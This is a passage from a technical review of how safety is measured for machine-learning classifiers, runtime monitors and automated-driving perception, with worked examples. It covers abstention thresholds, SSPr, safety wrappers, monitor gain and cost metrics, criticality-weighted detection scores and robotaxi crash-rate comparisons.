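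A failure in such a test is easy to interpret, provided that the generated scene really meets the condition. An increase in neuron coverage is meaningful for safety only if a statistical link between coverage and faults has been proven. A pass is less informative than a failure, because the requirements cover only some of the conditions for correct behaviour and the generator is trained on the same images as the network. If those images include no overturned lorries, the generated tests may not include any either.

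In aviation, developers derive tests from requirements, then use structural metrics to find what those tests left out. Developers of a neural network can take the first step, but no structural metric has been shown to work for the second.

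## Safety metrics for classifiers that can decline to answer

The metrics so far apply to networks that answer every input. A system can instead let a classifier abstain, meaning it gives no answer that the system may act on. If the hypothetical car's network is unsure whether a person is ahead, the car can slow down instead of treating the road as empty. Abstention turns some wrong answers into missing ones, which a system can detect immediately. But a car that slowed down at every doubtful image would often travel too slowly to be useful. Metrics therefore have to cover both the remaining errors and the answers lost to abstention.

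### Two thresholds and a "do not know" zone

*On the Evaluation Measures for Machine Learning Algorithms for Safety-critical Systems* (2019), by Gharib and Bondavalli, is one of two short papers that Sovrano and Masetti cited as examples of preliminary safety metrics. Gharib and Bondavalli argue that moving a classifier's single threshold cannot make it safe, because reducing misses increases false alarms. They borrow the engineering idea of a safety margin and use two thresholds. A score above the upper threshold means "yes", a score below the lower one means "no", and a score between them means "I do not know", in which case the system does not base any safety-critical decision on the classifier. Developers should place the thresholds so that wrong "yes" and "no" answers stay within a tolerable hazard rate.

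Suppose the car's developers choose thresholds of 0.1 and 0.9 and test the network on 1,000 images.

| | Below 0.1: "no" | 0.1 to 0.9: "do not know" | Above 0.9: "yes" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 images with a person (P) | 1 false negative | 29 (NP-P) | 70 true positives |
| 900 images without a person (N) | 810 true negatives | 88 (NP-N) | 2 false positives |

The paper defines eight rates, in which NP stands for "no prediction".

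| Rate | Formula | Result |
|---|---|---|
| True positive rate | TP / P | 70% |
| True negative rate | TN / N | 90% |
| Prediction rate | (TP + TN) / (P + N) | 88% |
| True positive lost rate | NP-P / P | 29% |
| True negative lost rate | NP-N / N | 9.8% |
| No prediction rate | (NP-P + NP-N) / (P + N) | 11.7% |
| Share of positives in the zone | NP-P / (NP-P + NP-N) | 24.8% |
| Share of negatives in the zone | NP-N / (NP-P + NP-N) | 75.2% |

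Gharib and Bondavalli also write the no prediction rate as 1 minus the prediction rate, which here gives 12% instead of 11.7%. The difference comes from the three wrong answers outside the zone, which they consider too few to matter. As a result, none of the eight rates separately measures the most dangerous outcome, in which the network confidently misses a person. If that person's score had been 0.5 instead of below 0.1, the true positive rate would still be 70%.

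Researchers in selective classification, the branch of machine learning that studies abstention, usually report two other metrics: coverage, the share of inputs that the classifier answers (unrelated to test coverage), and selective risk, the average loss on those inputs. The example has a coverage of 88.3% and, if every error counts as a loss of 1, a selective risk of 3/883, or 0.34%. Selective risk does count the confident miss, but an evaluator has to give that miss a higher loss than a false alarm to reflect the danger.

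The 2019 paper contains no experiment, so its rates are at step one of the four-step scale.

### The sufficiently safe prediction rate

In *Understanding the properness of incorporating machine learning algorithms in safety-critical systems* (2021), Gharib, Zoppi and Bondavalli introduced two further metrics, the sufficiently safe prediction rate (SSPr) and the no prediction rate (NPr). Their longer paper, *On the Properness of Incorporating Binary Classification Machine Learning Algorithms Into Safety-Critical Systems* (2022), gives an algorithm for computing them and a larger experiment. The 2022 paper assumes that only false negatives directly endanger people, while false positives mostly make the system less available. Every positive prediction therefore counts as sufficiently safe, but a negative prediction counts only if its score is outside the range where the classifier produces too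 many false negatives.

The limit is the acceptable level of risk (ALR), the largest tolerable share of false negatives among all predictions. The algorithm works roughly as follows:

1. Count every positive prediction as safe.
2. Divide the number of false negatives by the number of all predictions. If the result is within the ALR, count every negative prediction as safe too, and stop.
3. Otherwise, look at the false negatives with the highest score and those with the lowest score. Move whichever group is larger into an unsafe zone.
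4. Repeat step 3 until the false negatives outside the zone are within the ALR.
5. Count every negative prediction in the zone as unsafe, including the correct ones.

SSPr is the fraction of all predictions that are safe, and NPr is 1 minus SSPr. If a classifier gives a negative answer for two ranges of scores, such as very low and very high ones, the algorithm also treats each range separately and keeps whichever result leaves more predictions usable.

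Gharib and colleagues illustrate the idea with two invented classifiers and 76 test cases. Both classifiers have 65 true positives, 4 true negatives, 4 false positives and 3 false negatives, so they have the same accuracy (90.8%) and F1 (94.9%). Both give a negative answer for scores from 7 to 9, but their false negatives are distributed differently.

| Score | First classifier | Second classifier |
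|---|---|---|
| 7 | 1 correct, 1 false negative | 1 correct, 3 false negatives |
| 8 | 2 correct, 1 false negative | 2 correct |
| 9 | 1 correct, 1 false negative | 1 correct |

With an ALR of 0.01, even one false negative is too many, because 1/76 is 1.3%. The first classifier has a false negative at every score, so it loses all seven negative predictions, and its SSPr is 69/76, or 90.8%. The second loses only the four predictions with a score of 7, so its SSPr is 72/76, or 94.7%. The confusion matrix cannot show this difference, which matters for deciding when to trust a negative prediction.

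### The experiment on network attacks

Gharib and colleagues ran 12 classifiers on each of nine public datasets of network traffic, for 108 runs in total. They had in mind an intrusion detector for a car's internal network, where an undetected attacker could take over the brakes or the steering. All the classifiers were unsupervised, so they learned without labels and could in principle also detect new kinds of attack. The researchers used up to 200,000 records from each dataset, half for training and half for testing. They took the ALR of 0.01 from a safety case based on ISO 26262.

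SSPr was 100% in 19 runs and above 90% in 43. Gharib and colleagues concluded that the classifiers in those 43 runs could potentially be used in the system. Four of the runs they discuss show that SSPr depends only weakly on the number of misses.

| Classifier and dataset | Missed attacks as a share of all predictions | SSPr |
|---|---|---|
| LOF on UNSW-NB15 | 6.58% | above 90% |
| Isolation Forest on ADFANet | about 0.25% | 69.1% |
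| ODIN on CICIDS18 | 1.97% | 51.3% |
| ODIN on ISCX12 | 0.8% | 50.0% |

LOF missed by far the most attacks, but most of the misses fell within a narrow range of scores, so a small unsafe zone removed them. ODIN's misses were spread across all its negative predictions, so none of those predictions were usable.

The results for Isolation Forest and for ODIN on ISCX12 do not fit the stated tolerance. Both missed fewer than 1% of all cases, so with an ALR of 0.01 the algorithm should have stopped at step 2 with an SSPr of 100%. (The 0.25% for Isolation Forest follows from its recall of 99.2% and a share of attacks of about 31%.) The software may have compared a percentage with 0.01, which would make the real tolerance 0.01% instead of 1%. The paper's remark that the 19 perfect runs had a false-negative percentage below 0.01 also suggests this. If so, more runs would have passed at the intended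 tolerance, and the count of 43 is too low.

Gharib and colleagues also compared SSPr with conventional metrics. For each metric, they took the 43 best runs and counted how many had an SSPr above 90%. The overlap was 36 for recall, 18 for F2 (a version of F1 that gives recall more weight), 6 for accuracy and 4 for the false-positive rate. They see this as evidence that SSPr measures something most conventional metrics do not. But two random selections of 43 runs from 108 would share about 17 on average, so an overlap of 6 with accuracy is well below chance. Runs with a high SSPr thus tended to have poor accuracy, probably because every alarm counts as safe under SSPr.

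### Weaknesses of the rate

SSPr treats every alarm as safe, so a classifier can score 100% by always raising one. In one run, a support vector machine (SVM) trained on ADFANet labelled every record an attack. It had no false negatives and an SSPr of 100%, but its accuracy was 31% and its Matthews coefficient was 0. Another classifier, FastABOD, had the same SSPr on the same data with an accuracy of 99.3%. Gharib and colleagues point out this limitation and recommend using SSPr together with conventional metrics. A minimum SSPr would be useless as the only acceptance criterion, since a car that brakes at every image would meet it.

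A classifier that never raises an alarm can also score 100%. In the earlier test of 10,000 images, a detector that never reports anyone misses all 100 pedestrians. These misses are 1% of the predictions, which is within an ALR of 0.01, so the algorithm would count every prediction as sufficiently safe. The tolerance is a share of all predictions, so the many empty images keep the share of misses low. Gharib and colleagues assume a low-demand operating mode, for which IEC 61508 divides dangerous failures by demands. For the pedestrian detector, the demands are the images with a person, and the detector fails on all of them.

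The same dilution affects the 76 cases. With an ALR of 0.02, the first classifier could keep its two predictions with a score of 7, because a single remaining false negative is 1.3% of all cases. The system would then treat both predictions as sufficiently safe, although one is wrong. Dividing the remaining false negatives by the number of negative predictions outside the zone would make this problem visible.

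The zone's limits also depend on the sample. The algorithm sets them using the same labelled cases on which it counts the usable predictions. In the 76-case example, the second classifier keeps three negative predictions, all correct, but with only three cases the exact 95% interval for the error rate extends to 71%. *Probabilistic Safety Regions Via Finite Families of Scalable Classifiers* (Carlevaro, Alamo and colleagues, 2023) addresses this kind of uncertainty by looking for a region of inputs in which the number of misclassifications stays within a limit with a stated probability.

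A stated probability still does not protect against distribution shift. Suppose six of the 29 pedestrians in the car's "do not know" zone have scores between 0.1 and 0.2, and at dusk the network gives every person a score 0.1 lower. These six fall below the lower threshold, so the number of confident misses rises from one to seven. The car would slow down less often for people, and nothing would alert the driver. In Kopanitsa's clinical systems, calibration drifted while the thresholds stayed fixed, which suggests that such changes are realistic.

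An ALR of 0.01 per prediction is also not a failure rate per hour. The 2019 paper gives the SIL 4 range of 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ per hour as an example of a tolerable hazard rate, whereas score thresholds control a proportion of predictions. Multiplying the ALR by the number of predictions per hour does not give a hazard rate, because misses on consecutive images are seldom independent. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) treats each use of a classifier as one independent demand, but describes this as approximate at best.

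Finally, all nine datasets contain network traffic, and results from unsupervised attack detectors provide little evidence about how often misses cluster in a narrow range for a supervised network that detects pedestrians. Gharib and colleagues argue that using only network traffic does not limit their findings, because they only wanted to show that the distribution of misses matters. They are right that it matters for any classifier with scores.

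SSPr and NPr are at step two of the scale. Independent use of them is hard to find, and no other group seems to have published a test of them. The University of Florence's repository lists seven Scopus citations for the 2021 paper, and *Concurrent Classifier Error Detection (CCED) in Large Scale Machine Learning Systems* (2023) cites both the 2019 and the 2022 papers. These citations alone don't show that the metrics were tested.

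### Safety wrappers

The Florence group has since focused on building classifiers that abstain. In a talk to a working group on dependable computing, Bondavalli (2024) recommended using fail-controlled mechanisms over pursuing perfect accuracy. He also listed the quantitative acceptance criteria for AI safety metrics as an open question.

A safety wrapper is software around a classifier that checks each answer and blocks those it predicts are wrong. *Ensembling Uncertainty Measures to Improve Safety of Black-Box Classifiers* (Zoppi, Ceccarelli and Bondavalli, 2023) describes SPROUT, a wrapper that does not need access to the classifier's internal workings. SPROUT computes nine kinds of uncertainty measure for each input, including the classifier's highest class probability, its agreement with a second classifier, and whether it gives similar inputs the same class. A random forest of 30 decision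 trees combines these measures to decide whether to pass the answer on or omit it.

Zoppi and colleagues divide all outputs into four groups by whether the answer was right and whether the wrapper passed it on. They do not report SSPr. The following shares come from their figures for a decision tree on UNSW-NB15.

| | Correct answer | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Passed on | 80.2% | 7.4% |
| Omitted | 5.0% | 7.4% |

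Without the wrapper, 14.8% of the answers were wrong. SPROUT omitted 12.4% of all answers, including half of the wrong ones and some correct ones. Of the answers it passed on, 8.4% (7.4/87.6) were still wrong. An engineer needs this last figure to judge how far to trust an answer from the wrapped classifier, because the system acts only on the answers it receives. Unlike SSPr, the table also shows the weakness of a classifier that always raises an alarm, because its false alarms count as wrong answers.

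Zoppi and colleagues used eight supervised classifiers and 33 datasets, covering network attacks, faked biometric data, hardware failures and simple images. They trained the random forest on results from 29 datasets and tested SPROUT on the other four. The best case was logistic regression on the network dataset SDN20, where SPROUT reduced the wrong answers that got through from 22.63% of all answers to zero. It omitted 22.64% of all answers, so almost none of those it omitted were correct.

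Part of this success may be due to the second classifier, XGBoost, which Zoppi and colleagues describe as notoriously good. SPROUT's measures of agreement with other classifiers were among the most influential. If XGBoost correctly classifies most of the inputs that logistic regression gets wrong, a developer might do as well with XGBoost alone. Some of the measures also take a long time to compute, which could be a problem in a car. Zoppi and colleagues did not test SPROUT with deep networks designed for images.

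The argument for wrappers is that a system can easily handle a missing answer. This requires a safe mode to fall back on, as does detecting unfamiliar input. An aircraft just before touchdown can therefore tolerate fewer missing answers than a machine that can stop at any time.

Later work from the group examines the trade-off between errors and omissions. In *Fail-Controlled Classifiers*, Khokhar, Zoppi and colleagues (2025) compared nine designs and found that the best choice depends on how many omissions the system can tolerate. In *Bringing Machine Learning Classifiers Into Critical Cyber-Physical Systems*, Sayin, Zoppi and colleagues report that combining several rejection strategies balances accuracy, rejections and cost well. Khokhar's doctoral thesis (2026) again found that such designs reject a substantial share of errors, and sometimes all of them. The group also published a benchmark,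 *Design, framework and benchmark of safety monitors for black-box classifiers*, in *Scientific Reports* (2026). These studies strengthen the case that abstention can filter out errors, but the same researchers developed most of the methods and ran the tests.

### Metrics for runtime monitors

A wrapper is one kind of runtime monitor, a separate component that watches an AI component in operation and can block its output or trigger a safe response. Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues (2022), in *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors*, proposed three metrics that apply to any such monitor. An evaluator first defines one score for how safe the outcome of a prediction is and another for how well the system carries out its mission. The metrics are differences between average scores:

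- Safety Gain (SG) = safety with the monitor − safety without it
- Residual Hazard (RH) = safety with a perfect network − safety with the real network and the monitor
- Availability Cost (AC) = mission score without the monitor − mission score with it

SG and RH add up to the hazard without the monitor. In the simplest version, every error is equally dangerous and every unnecessary rejection is equally undesirable. SG is then the share of all inputs on which the network is wrong and the monitor rejects the answer, RH is the share on which the network is wrong and the monitor accepts the answer, and AC is the share on which the network is right and the monitor rejects the answer.

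*Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) computes this version for a network that locates the runway in images from a landing aircraft. The network was wrong on 20.2% of 2,212 synthetic images. The paper tests three monitors. The first checks whether the aircraft's position and attitude are within the operational design domain. The second compares simple image properties, such as brightness, with those of the training images. The third checks whether values inside the network resemble those seen in correct detections.

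With all three monitors, SG was 0.097, RH 0.105 and AC 0.311. The monitors caught about 215 of the 447 errors, missed 232 and rejected 688 correct answers. They halved the hazard but rejected 40.8% of all images to do so. Rejecting the same share at random would have caught errors amounting to 0.408 × 0.202 = 8.2% of all images, not much less than the monitors' 9.7%. The error rate among accepted answers fell only from 20.2% to 0.105/0.592 = 17.7%.

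| Monitor | SG | RH | AC | Share of images rejected | SG from random rejection at the same rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operating conditions | 0.046 | 0.156 | 0.159 | 20.5% | 0.041 |
| Image properties | 0.041 | 0.161 | 0.150 | 19.1% | 0.039 |
| Values inside the network | 0.040 | 0.162 | 0.066 | 10.6% | 0.021 |
| All three | 0.097 | 0.105 | 0.311 | 40.8% | 0.082 |

Only the monitor of internal values did clearly better than chance. The comparison is slightly unfair to the monitor of operating conditions, which is meant to reject images from outside the domain even when the network would classify them correctly. But it shows that SG is hard to interpret without the rejection rate. Dario and colleagues conclude that the monitors reduce availability too much for use in a safety-critical system.

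They then added blur, fog, noise and brightness changes to the images, which reversed the ranking of the monitors. Under the strongest noise, the network was wrong on 81.6% of images. The monitor of image properties rejected every image, so RH was zero and the system was safe but useless. The monitor of internal values rejected 13.2% of images, but the errors it caught made up only 4.7% of all images, compared with the 10.8% expected from random rejection at the same rate. This monitor had worked on clean images but was worse than chance after the shift, a danger with any abstention rule fitted to one set of data.

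#### Counting accidents instead of errors

An evaluator can also use the general definitions to score what happens to the whole system. Guerin and colleagues did this in a driving simulator, using a scene in which a pedestrian steps out from between parked cars. They ran the scene 53 times with various image faults and a monitor that stops the car when it detects an anomaly.

| What the evaluator counts | SG | RH | AC |
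|---|---|---|---|
| Errors of the pedestrian detector | 0.187 | 0.060 | 0.065 |
| Collisions and time spent driving | 0.075 | 0.075 | 0.800 |

The monitor removed about three-quarters of the hazard with little downside when judged by detector errors. In the simulation, it prevented only half of the accidents and cut the share of time the car spent driving by 80 percentage points. That drop is partly due to the set-up, which counted a run as stopped from the first emergency braking to the end, even if the alarm was false. The accident estimate is also imprecise, because only about eight accidents occurred without the monitor. Even so, the results show that error counts alone can make a monitor look much better than it is.

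In another experiment, a drone had to choose an emergency landing site from images, and its monitor rejected sites that seemed to contain roads or buildings. The monitor removed 80% of the hazard when Guerin and colleagues counted dangerous candidate sites, but only about a third when they scored the site where the drone would land. Rejecting a good site can leave the drone with a worse one, or force it to open its parachute where it is. Safety Gain includes this harm and is negative when rejections do more harm than good, whereas selective risk misses it because it counts only the answers that the system accepts.

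Evaluators therefore have to report which safety score they used along with the three metrics. The survey *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (2024) likewise calls for evaluating monitors within the complete system, for example by simulating the same scenarios with and without the monitor. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) uses the three metrics to benchmark a monitor for a driving system. The metrics have been used more widely than SSPr, but their use remains limited, and three of their four inventors took part in the runway study.

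The error-based version is at step two of the scale. The accident-based version measures failures of the complete system directly, at least in simulation, rather than predicting them. Its results still depend on the simulator and the chosen mix of scenarios. To move the error-based version to step three, researchers would have to compare many monitors and show that those with a higher error-based Safety Gain also prevent more accidents. The driving experiment tested only one monitor, and its two results conflicted.

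## Safety metrics for perception and automated driving

In the driving simulation by Guerin and colleagues, a monitor looked much better when evaluated by counting detector errors than by counting accidents. Error counts mislead partly because many detector errors are harmless. Suppose a car is moving at 5 metres per second and its detector misses two pedestrians. One stands 5 metres straight ahead. The other is behind a wire fence, 64 metres ahead and 48 metres to the side. Both misses lower recall equally, although only the first is likely to end in a collision.

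### Weighting objects by danger

Ceccarelli and Montecchi (2022), in *Evaluating Object (mis)Detection from a Safety and Reliability Perspective*, give each object a weight called criticality. They assume that the car and the object both keep their present velocity, and calculate three quantities: the distance now, the smallest distance the two will reach, and the time until they reach it. Each quantity *x* gets a score between 0 and 1,

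score = max(0, 1 − *x*² / *Z*²),

where *Z* is a limit beyond which the quantity no longer matters. If the three scores are *D*, *R* and *T*, then

criticality = 1 − (1 − *D*)(1 − *R*)(1 − *T*).

With limits of 20 metres, 20 metres and 8 seconds, one of the settings in the paper, the two pedestrians get these values:

| | Pedestrian ahead | Pedestrian behind the fence |
|---|---|---|
| Distance now | 5 m, score 0.94 | 80 m, score 0 |
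| Smallest distance | 0 m, score 1 | 48 m, score 0 |
| Time until then | 1 s, score 0.98 | 12.8 s, score 0 |
| Criticality | 1 | 0 |

Safety-weighted recall is the total criticality of the objects the detector found divided by the total criticality of all objects present. Suppose a scene contains one pedestrian ahead of the car and another whose criticality is zero. A detector that finds only one of them has an ordinary recall of 50%, whichever one it finds. Its safety-weighted recall is 100% if it finds the pedestrian ahead and zero if it finds the other. A corresponding version of precision gives more weight to false alarms close to the car or in its path, and the two measures are combined into a critical average precision.

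The weights can also be wrong. If the car drives at 10 metres per second, it will pass the far pedestrian after 6.4 seconds, which gives a time score and a criticality of 0.36, although the two will never be closer than 48 metres. The formula does not account for the fence. It also gives full weight to anything exactly on a collision course, so a vehicle 45 metres ahead that is very slightly slower than the car gets the same weight as the pedestrian 5 metres away.

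Ceccarelli and Montecchi compared nine detectors on 150 short drives from nuScenes, a public dataset recorded in Boston and Singapore, and counted only cars. They tried 1,500 combinations of limits. Ranking the detectors by critical average precision gave a different order from ranking them by ordinary average precision in 567 combinations when a detection had to be within half a metre of the true position, and in 1,425 when it had to be within four metres. Many of the reversals were between nearly equal detectors. In one example, the best two had average precisions of 0.889 and 0.886 and critical average precisions of 0.926 and 0.929. The experiment did not use the detectors to drive a car, so it cannot show which of them would cause fewer collisions.

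Other papers define relevance differently. *A Comprehensive Safety Metric to Evaluate Perception in Autonomous Systems* (2025, from a 2020 conference) penalises missed objects in zones where a collision is possible, and cautions that a good score does not guarantee a safe vehicle. *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving* (2026) weights each error by the effort the car would need to avoid a collision.

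A detector can also find an object but misplace it. Liao, Cheng and colleagues (2022), in *Improving the Safety of 3D Object Detectors in Autonomous Driving*, require that the predicted box cover the whole object as seen from the car and be no farther away than the object. Their later score multiplies the share of the object that the box covers by the ratio of true to predicted distance, with a maximum of 1. If the detector places a truck at 22 metres when it is 20 metres away, and the box covers 90% of it, the score is about 0.9 × 20/22 = 0.82. A box at 18 metres that covers the whole truck scores 1. An ordinary position error would be two metres for both boxes, but only the first could make the car brake too late. A detector could score 1 on every object by placing every box directly in front of the car, so Liao and colleagues want developers to use accuracy metrics as well.

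### Scores based on a planner

Instead of choosing weights by hand, an evaluator can measure how much a detector's errors change the car's plan. Philion, Kar and Fidler (2020), in *Learning to Evaluate Perception Models Using Planner-Centric Metrics*, trained a neural planner on 1.2 million recorded vehicle paths. From a map and a list of objects, it calculates how likely the car is to be at each position over the next four seconds. The evaluator runs it once with the true objects, which gives a distribution *P*, and once with the detector's objects, which gives *Q*. Planning KL-Divergence (PKL) is

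PKL = Σ over future times of Σ over positions of *P* ln(*P*/*Q*).

It is zero for a perfect detector. In a simplified case with one future time and two positions, suppose the planner gives a probability of 0.9 to stopping and 0.1 to driving on when the list includes the pedestrian ahead, and 0.2 and 0.8 when it does not. The missed pedestrian then contributes

0.9 ln(0.9/0.2) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.8) ≈ 1.15.

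Removing the pedestrian behind the fence would probably leave the plan unchanged and add nothing to PKL. But a falsely detected pedestrian that made the car stop unnecessarily could also add 1.15. PKL therefore measures how much detection errors change the plan, which isn't the same as how dangerous they are.

Philion and colleagues compared planning KL-divergence (PKL) with the nuScenes Detection Score (NDS), which combines mean average precision with errors in position, size, direction and speed. They showed paid online workers 75 scenes in which the two metrics disagreed about which of two sets of errors was more dangerous. The workers agreed with PKL in 79% of 730 responses. Some of the comments suggested that not everyone had understood the task, and the study compared the metrics with opinions about danger rather than with collisions. The PKL calculation also assumes that other road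 users do not react to what the car does.

A planner-based score depends on the planner, so *Transcendental Idealism of Planner* (2023) advises comparing scores only if they come from the same planner. *The Decision Value of Perception Compute* (2026) tested two planners on 1,440 recorded situations, giving each the objects that a low-compute detector and a full detector would report. The choice of detector affected the collision result in 24 situations with one planner and in one situation with the other.

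### Correlation with simulated collisions

Researchers can only find out whether any of these scores predicts harm by letting the car drive. In a closed-loop simulation, the car acts on what its detector reports, and its actions change what it encounters next. *On Offline Evaluation of 3D Object Detection for Autonomous Driving* (Schreier, Renz and colleagues, 2023) tests each of 16 detectors in the same simulated car on 36 routes of about 1.5 kilometres in dense traffic, changing only the detector. It then correlates each metric with the number of collisions and with a driving score that combines progress along the route with penalties for collisions and traffic violations.

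*Safety-Aligned 3D Object Detection* (Liao, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar test of NDS-USC, the average of NDS and the paper's own score for coverage and distance. All correlations in the table are absolute values.

| Metric | Schreier: collisions | Schreier: driving score | Liao: collision rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average precision | 0.903 | 0.805 | 0.699 |
| NDS | 0.907 | 0.852 | 0.806 |
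| NDS-USC | – | – | 0.925 |
| Average precision with direction of travel | 0.894 | 0.742 | – |
| Average difference between planned paths | 0.770 | 0.784 | – |
| Difference between the paths' end points | 0.653 | 0.703 | – |

Ordinary average precision did surprisingly well in the first test. The two planner-based metrics were the worst at predicting collisions, even though Schreier and colleagues computed the path differences with the same planner that drove the car, which should have favoured those metrics. They did not test PKL. Weighting average precision by the inverse of distance raised its correlation with collisions to 0.955 but lowered its correlation with the driving score. Schreier and colleagues suggest that the second correlation probably fell because the weighting rewards cautious cars that complete less of their route.

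Sixteen detectors are a small sample. By the usual approximation, the 95% interval for a correlation of 0.903 is about 0.74 to 0.97, and for 0.770 it is about 0.44 to 0.92. These intervals are too narrow because the 16 detectors are eight designs at two stages of training, so they are not independent. The half-trained versions probably also raised the correlations by widening the range of quality. A metric that separates poor detectors from good ones may still be little help in choosing between two good ones. Schreier and colleagues recommend such metrics for rough comparisons.

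The inventors of NDS-USC ran the second test themselves, so it was not independent, and their 2026 account gives neither the number of detectors nor the number of scenarios. Average precision had a correlation of 0.699 in this test and 0.903 in the first, so a correlation found with one simulator and planner may not hold with another. But both tests support giving extra weight to objects near the car. Liao and colleagues also added a related distance-weighted measure to the training of a model that plans directly from sensor data, and the model's collision rate fell by almost 30%. This is useful evidence because the measure remained linked to collisions when it was used as a training target.

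These results put average precision, its distance-weighted version and NDS at step three of the four-step scale for lidar detectors (which measure distance with laser pulses) in one simulator with one planner. NDS-USC is also at step three, pending an independent test. Critical average precision and PKL remain at step two. The results do not extend to every score computed on recorded data. In an earlier simulation study, *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models* (2018), errors in predicting an expert's driving actions correlated only very weakly with how well the car drove.

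Braking errors are worth counting as well as collisions. *Check Your Blind Spots* (2026) tested several perception systems, driving 155 simulated routes three times with each. It counted how often the car failed to brake when it had to and how often it braked hard for no reason. All the systems used the same detector but ran it on different parts of the image, so a single score for the detector would not distinguish them. The system that ran it where an unseen object would change the car's decision had the fewest failures of both kinds.

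### Near misses and interventions

Engineers also measure the behaviour of the whole vehicle. Time to collision is the gap to another road user divided by the speed at which the gap is closing. A car 20 metres behind another and closing at 5 metres per second has a time to collision of 4 seconds. Short times are a leading measure because they occur before any harm. They also occur much more often than crashes. However, two cars travelling 5 metres apart at the same speed on a motorway have an infinite time to collision, and the rear car will still hit the front car if the front car brakes hard.

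Responsibility-sensitive safety (RSS), a set of rules that Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua proposed in 2017, covers that case with a minimum distance:

distance = *vρ* + ½*aρ*² + (*v* + *aρ*)² / 2*b* − *w*² / 2*c*.

Here *v* and *w* are the speeds of the rear and front cars, *ρ* is the rear car's response time, *a* is its maximum acceleration during that time, *b* is the braking it is guaranteed to achieve, and *c* is the front car's maximum braking. If both cars drive at 15 metres per second, the response time is 0.5 seconds, and *a* = 2, *b* = 4 and *c* = 8 m/s², the distance is about 26 metres. If *b* is 6 instead of 4, it is 15 metres. A developer can therefore remove many violations by assuming a higher value for *b*.

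More seriously, both measures can leave out dangerous situations when the car calculates them from its own perception. If the detector misses a pedestrian ahead, the car records neither a short time to collision nor a violation of the minimum distance. Evaluators therefore have to compare the car's record with an independent one, such as data from a second sensor or human labels.

Disengagements per mile measures how often a human test driver takes over or the system hands back control. Disengagements usually occur before any harm does, but their rate depends on the driver's caution, the routes and the company's definition of a disengagement. A company can lower the rate without making the car safer by telling its drivers to intervene later or by testing on empty roads. The metric also stops applying once nobody sits behind the wheel. Liao and colleagues add that such figures give a general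 idea of a vehicle's performance but little insight into its components.

### Safety performance indicators

A safety performance indicator, a term associated with the standard UL 4600, links a measurement to a claim in the argument for a vehicle's safety. The claim might be that the detector stops detecting a pedestrian within 30 metres for more than half a second in fewer than one in 10,000 encounters. If the fleet exceeds that rate, the claim is false and the argument needs correcting, even if nobody has been hurt. If the claim matters to safety, the indicator can reveal a problem before it causes harm, but it cannot reveal a hazard that the developers left out of their argument.

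The limit also needs justification. Schnitzer, Kilian and colleagues worked on the safety argument for a driverless regional train. In *Landscape of AI safety concerns* (2024), they warn that fixed limits for each component metric can create false confidence, because a component's effect on the system may be unclear. They want safety, AI and domain experts to assess the evidence together.

An average over all driving can also hide a problem that occurs only in certain conditions. In *CUBICS*, Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026) propose separate estimates for situations such as rain at night. The data can come from shadow mode, the driving equivalent of silent deployment in hospitals.

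The method also measures the uncertainty that comes from limited data. With *n* observations in a situation and a prior weight of 2, the uncertainty is 2 / (*n* + 2), or about 0.02 after 100 observations. If the fleet has met only three people in snow and detected all of them, the uncertainty is 0.4, and with equal prior odds the estimated miss rate is 0.5 × 0.4 = 20% instead of zero. Herd and colleagues tested the method on a detector of road users and found weaknesses and gaps in the data that a single overall rate did not show. They have not yet combined estimates for several components into one for a whole vehicle.

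### Crash rates of driverless fleets

Crash rates measure harm directly, but only after crashes have happened. The largest published record comes from Waymo, an American robotaxi company. Its regularly updated data page, *Safety Impact*, covers 271.3 million miles without a human driver in five urban areas up to June 2026. The page compares the fleet's crashes, regardless of fault, with those expected of average human drivers over the same distance.

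| Outcome | Waymo | Expected of human drivers | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% | 85% to 99% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% | 77% to 85% |
| Any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% | 79% to 85% |

The crash counts follow from the published differences and percentages. The intervals cover only chance variation in Waymo's count and treat the human figure as exact, so the real uncertainty is greater.

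The result has been stable as mileage has grown. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) summarises two earlier comparisons by Kusano and colleagues, which underlie the data page's method. The first covered 7.1 million miles and found 80% fewer crashes with a reported injury and 55% fewer crashes reported to the police. The second covered 56.7 million miles and found that the largest reduction was in collisions between vehicles at intersections. After more than 220 million miles, Waymo (2026) reported reductions of 94%, 82% and 82% for the three outcomes in the table.

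The fleet's improvement over human drivers varies by type of crash. By June 2026, the fleet had been in 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, where human drivers would have had 404, and in 7 with pedestrians instead of 93. It had also been in 88 front-to-rear injury crashes, only 48% fewer than human drivers would have had. These now make up almost half of the fleet's injury crashes.

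### The human baseline

Waymo reports every contact that causes or allegedly causes damage. In 41% of its reported vehicle-to-vehicle and single-vehicle crashes, no vehicle's speed changed by as much as one mile per hour. Human drivers seldom report such contacts to the police, so comparing all of Waymo's reported crashes with police-reported human crashes would be unfair to Waymo. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) calculates 1.67 incidents per million autonomous miles, close to the 2.1 police-reported crashes per million miles for American drivers. This comparison can mislead because, as the paper notes, its incidents include near misses and software anomalies and come from several jurisdictions, while the mileage covers only California.

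Injury crashes are easier to compare, but the human rate still needs adjusting for unreported crashes. Waymo assumes that 32% of human injury crashes go unreported. Without this correction, the human rate would fall from 3.77 to about 2.56 per million miles, and Waymo's reduction relative to it would fall from 82% to 74%. The exact correction is open to dispute, but Waymo's rate is lower with or without it. Waymo makes no such correction for crashes involving serious injuries or airbag deployment, which probably understates the human rates.

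Location has a larger effect. Waymo limits the human benchmark to passenger vehicles on the kinds of road it uses, leaves out motorways, and gives more weight to the parts of each city where it drives most. The resulting human rate is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles in San Francisco and 2.49 in Los Angeles. Waymo's rates are 0.67 and 0.86, which are 90% and 65% lower. Most of the gap between these percentages comes from the difference in the human benchmark, and an error in the weighting would change the estimated reductions considerably.

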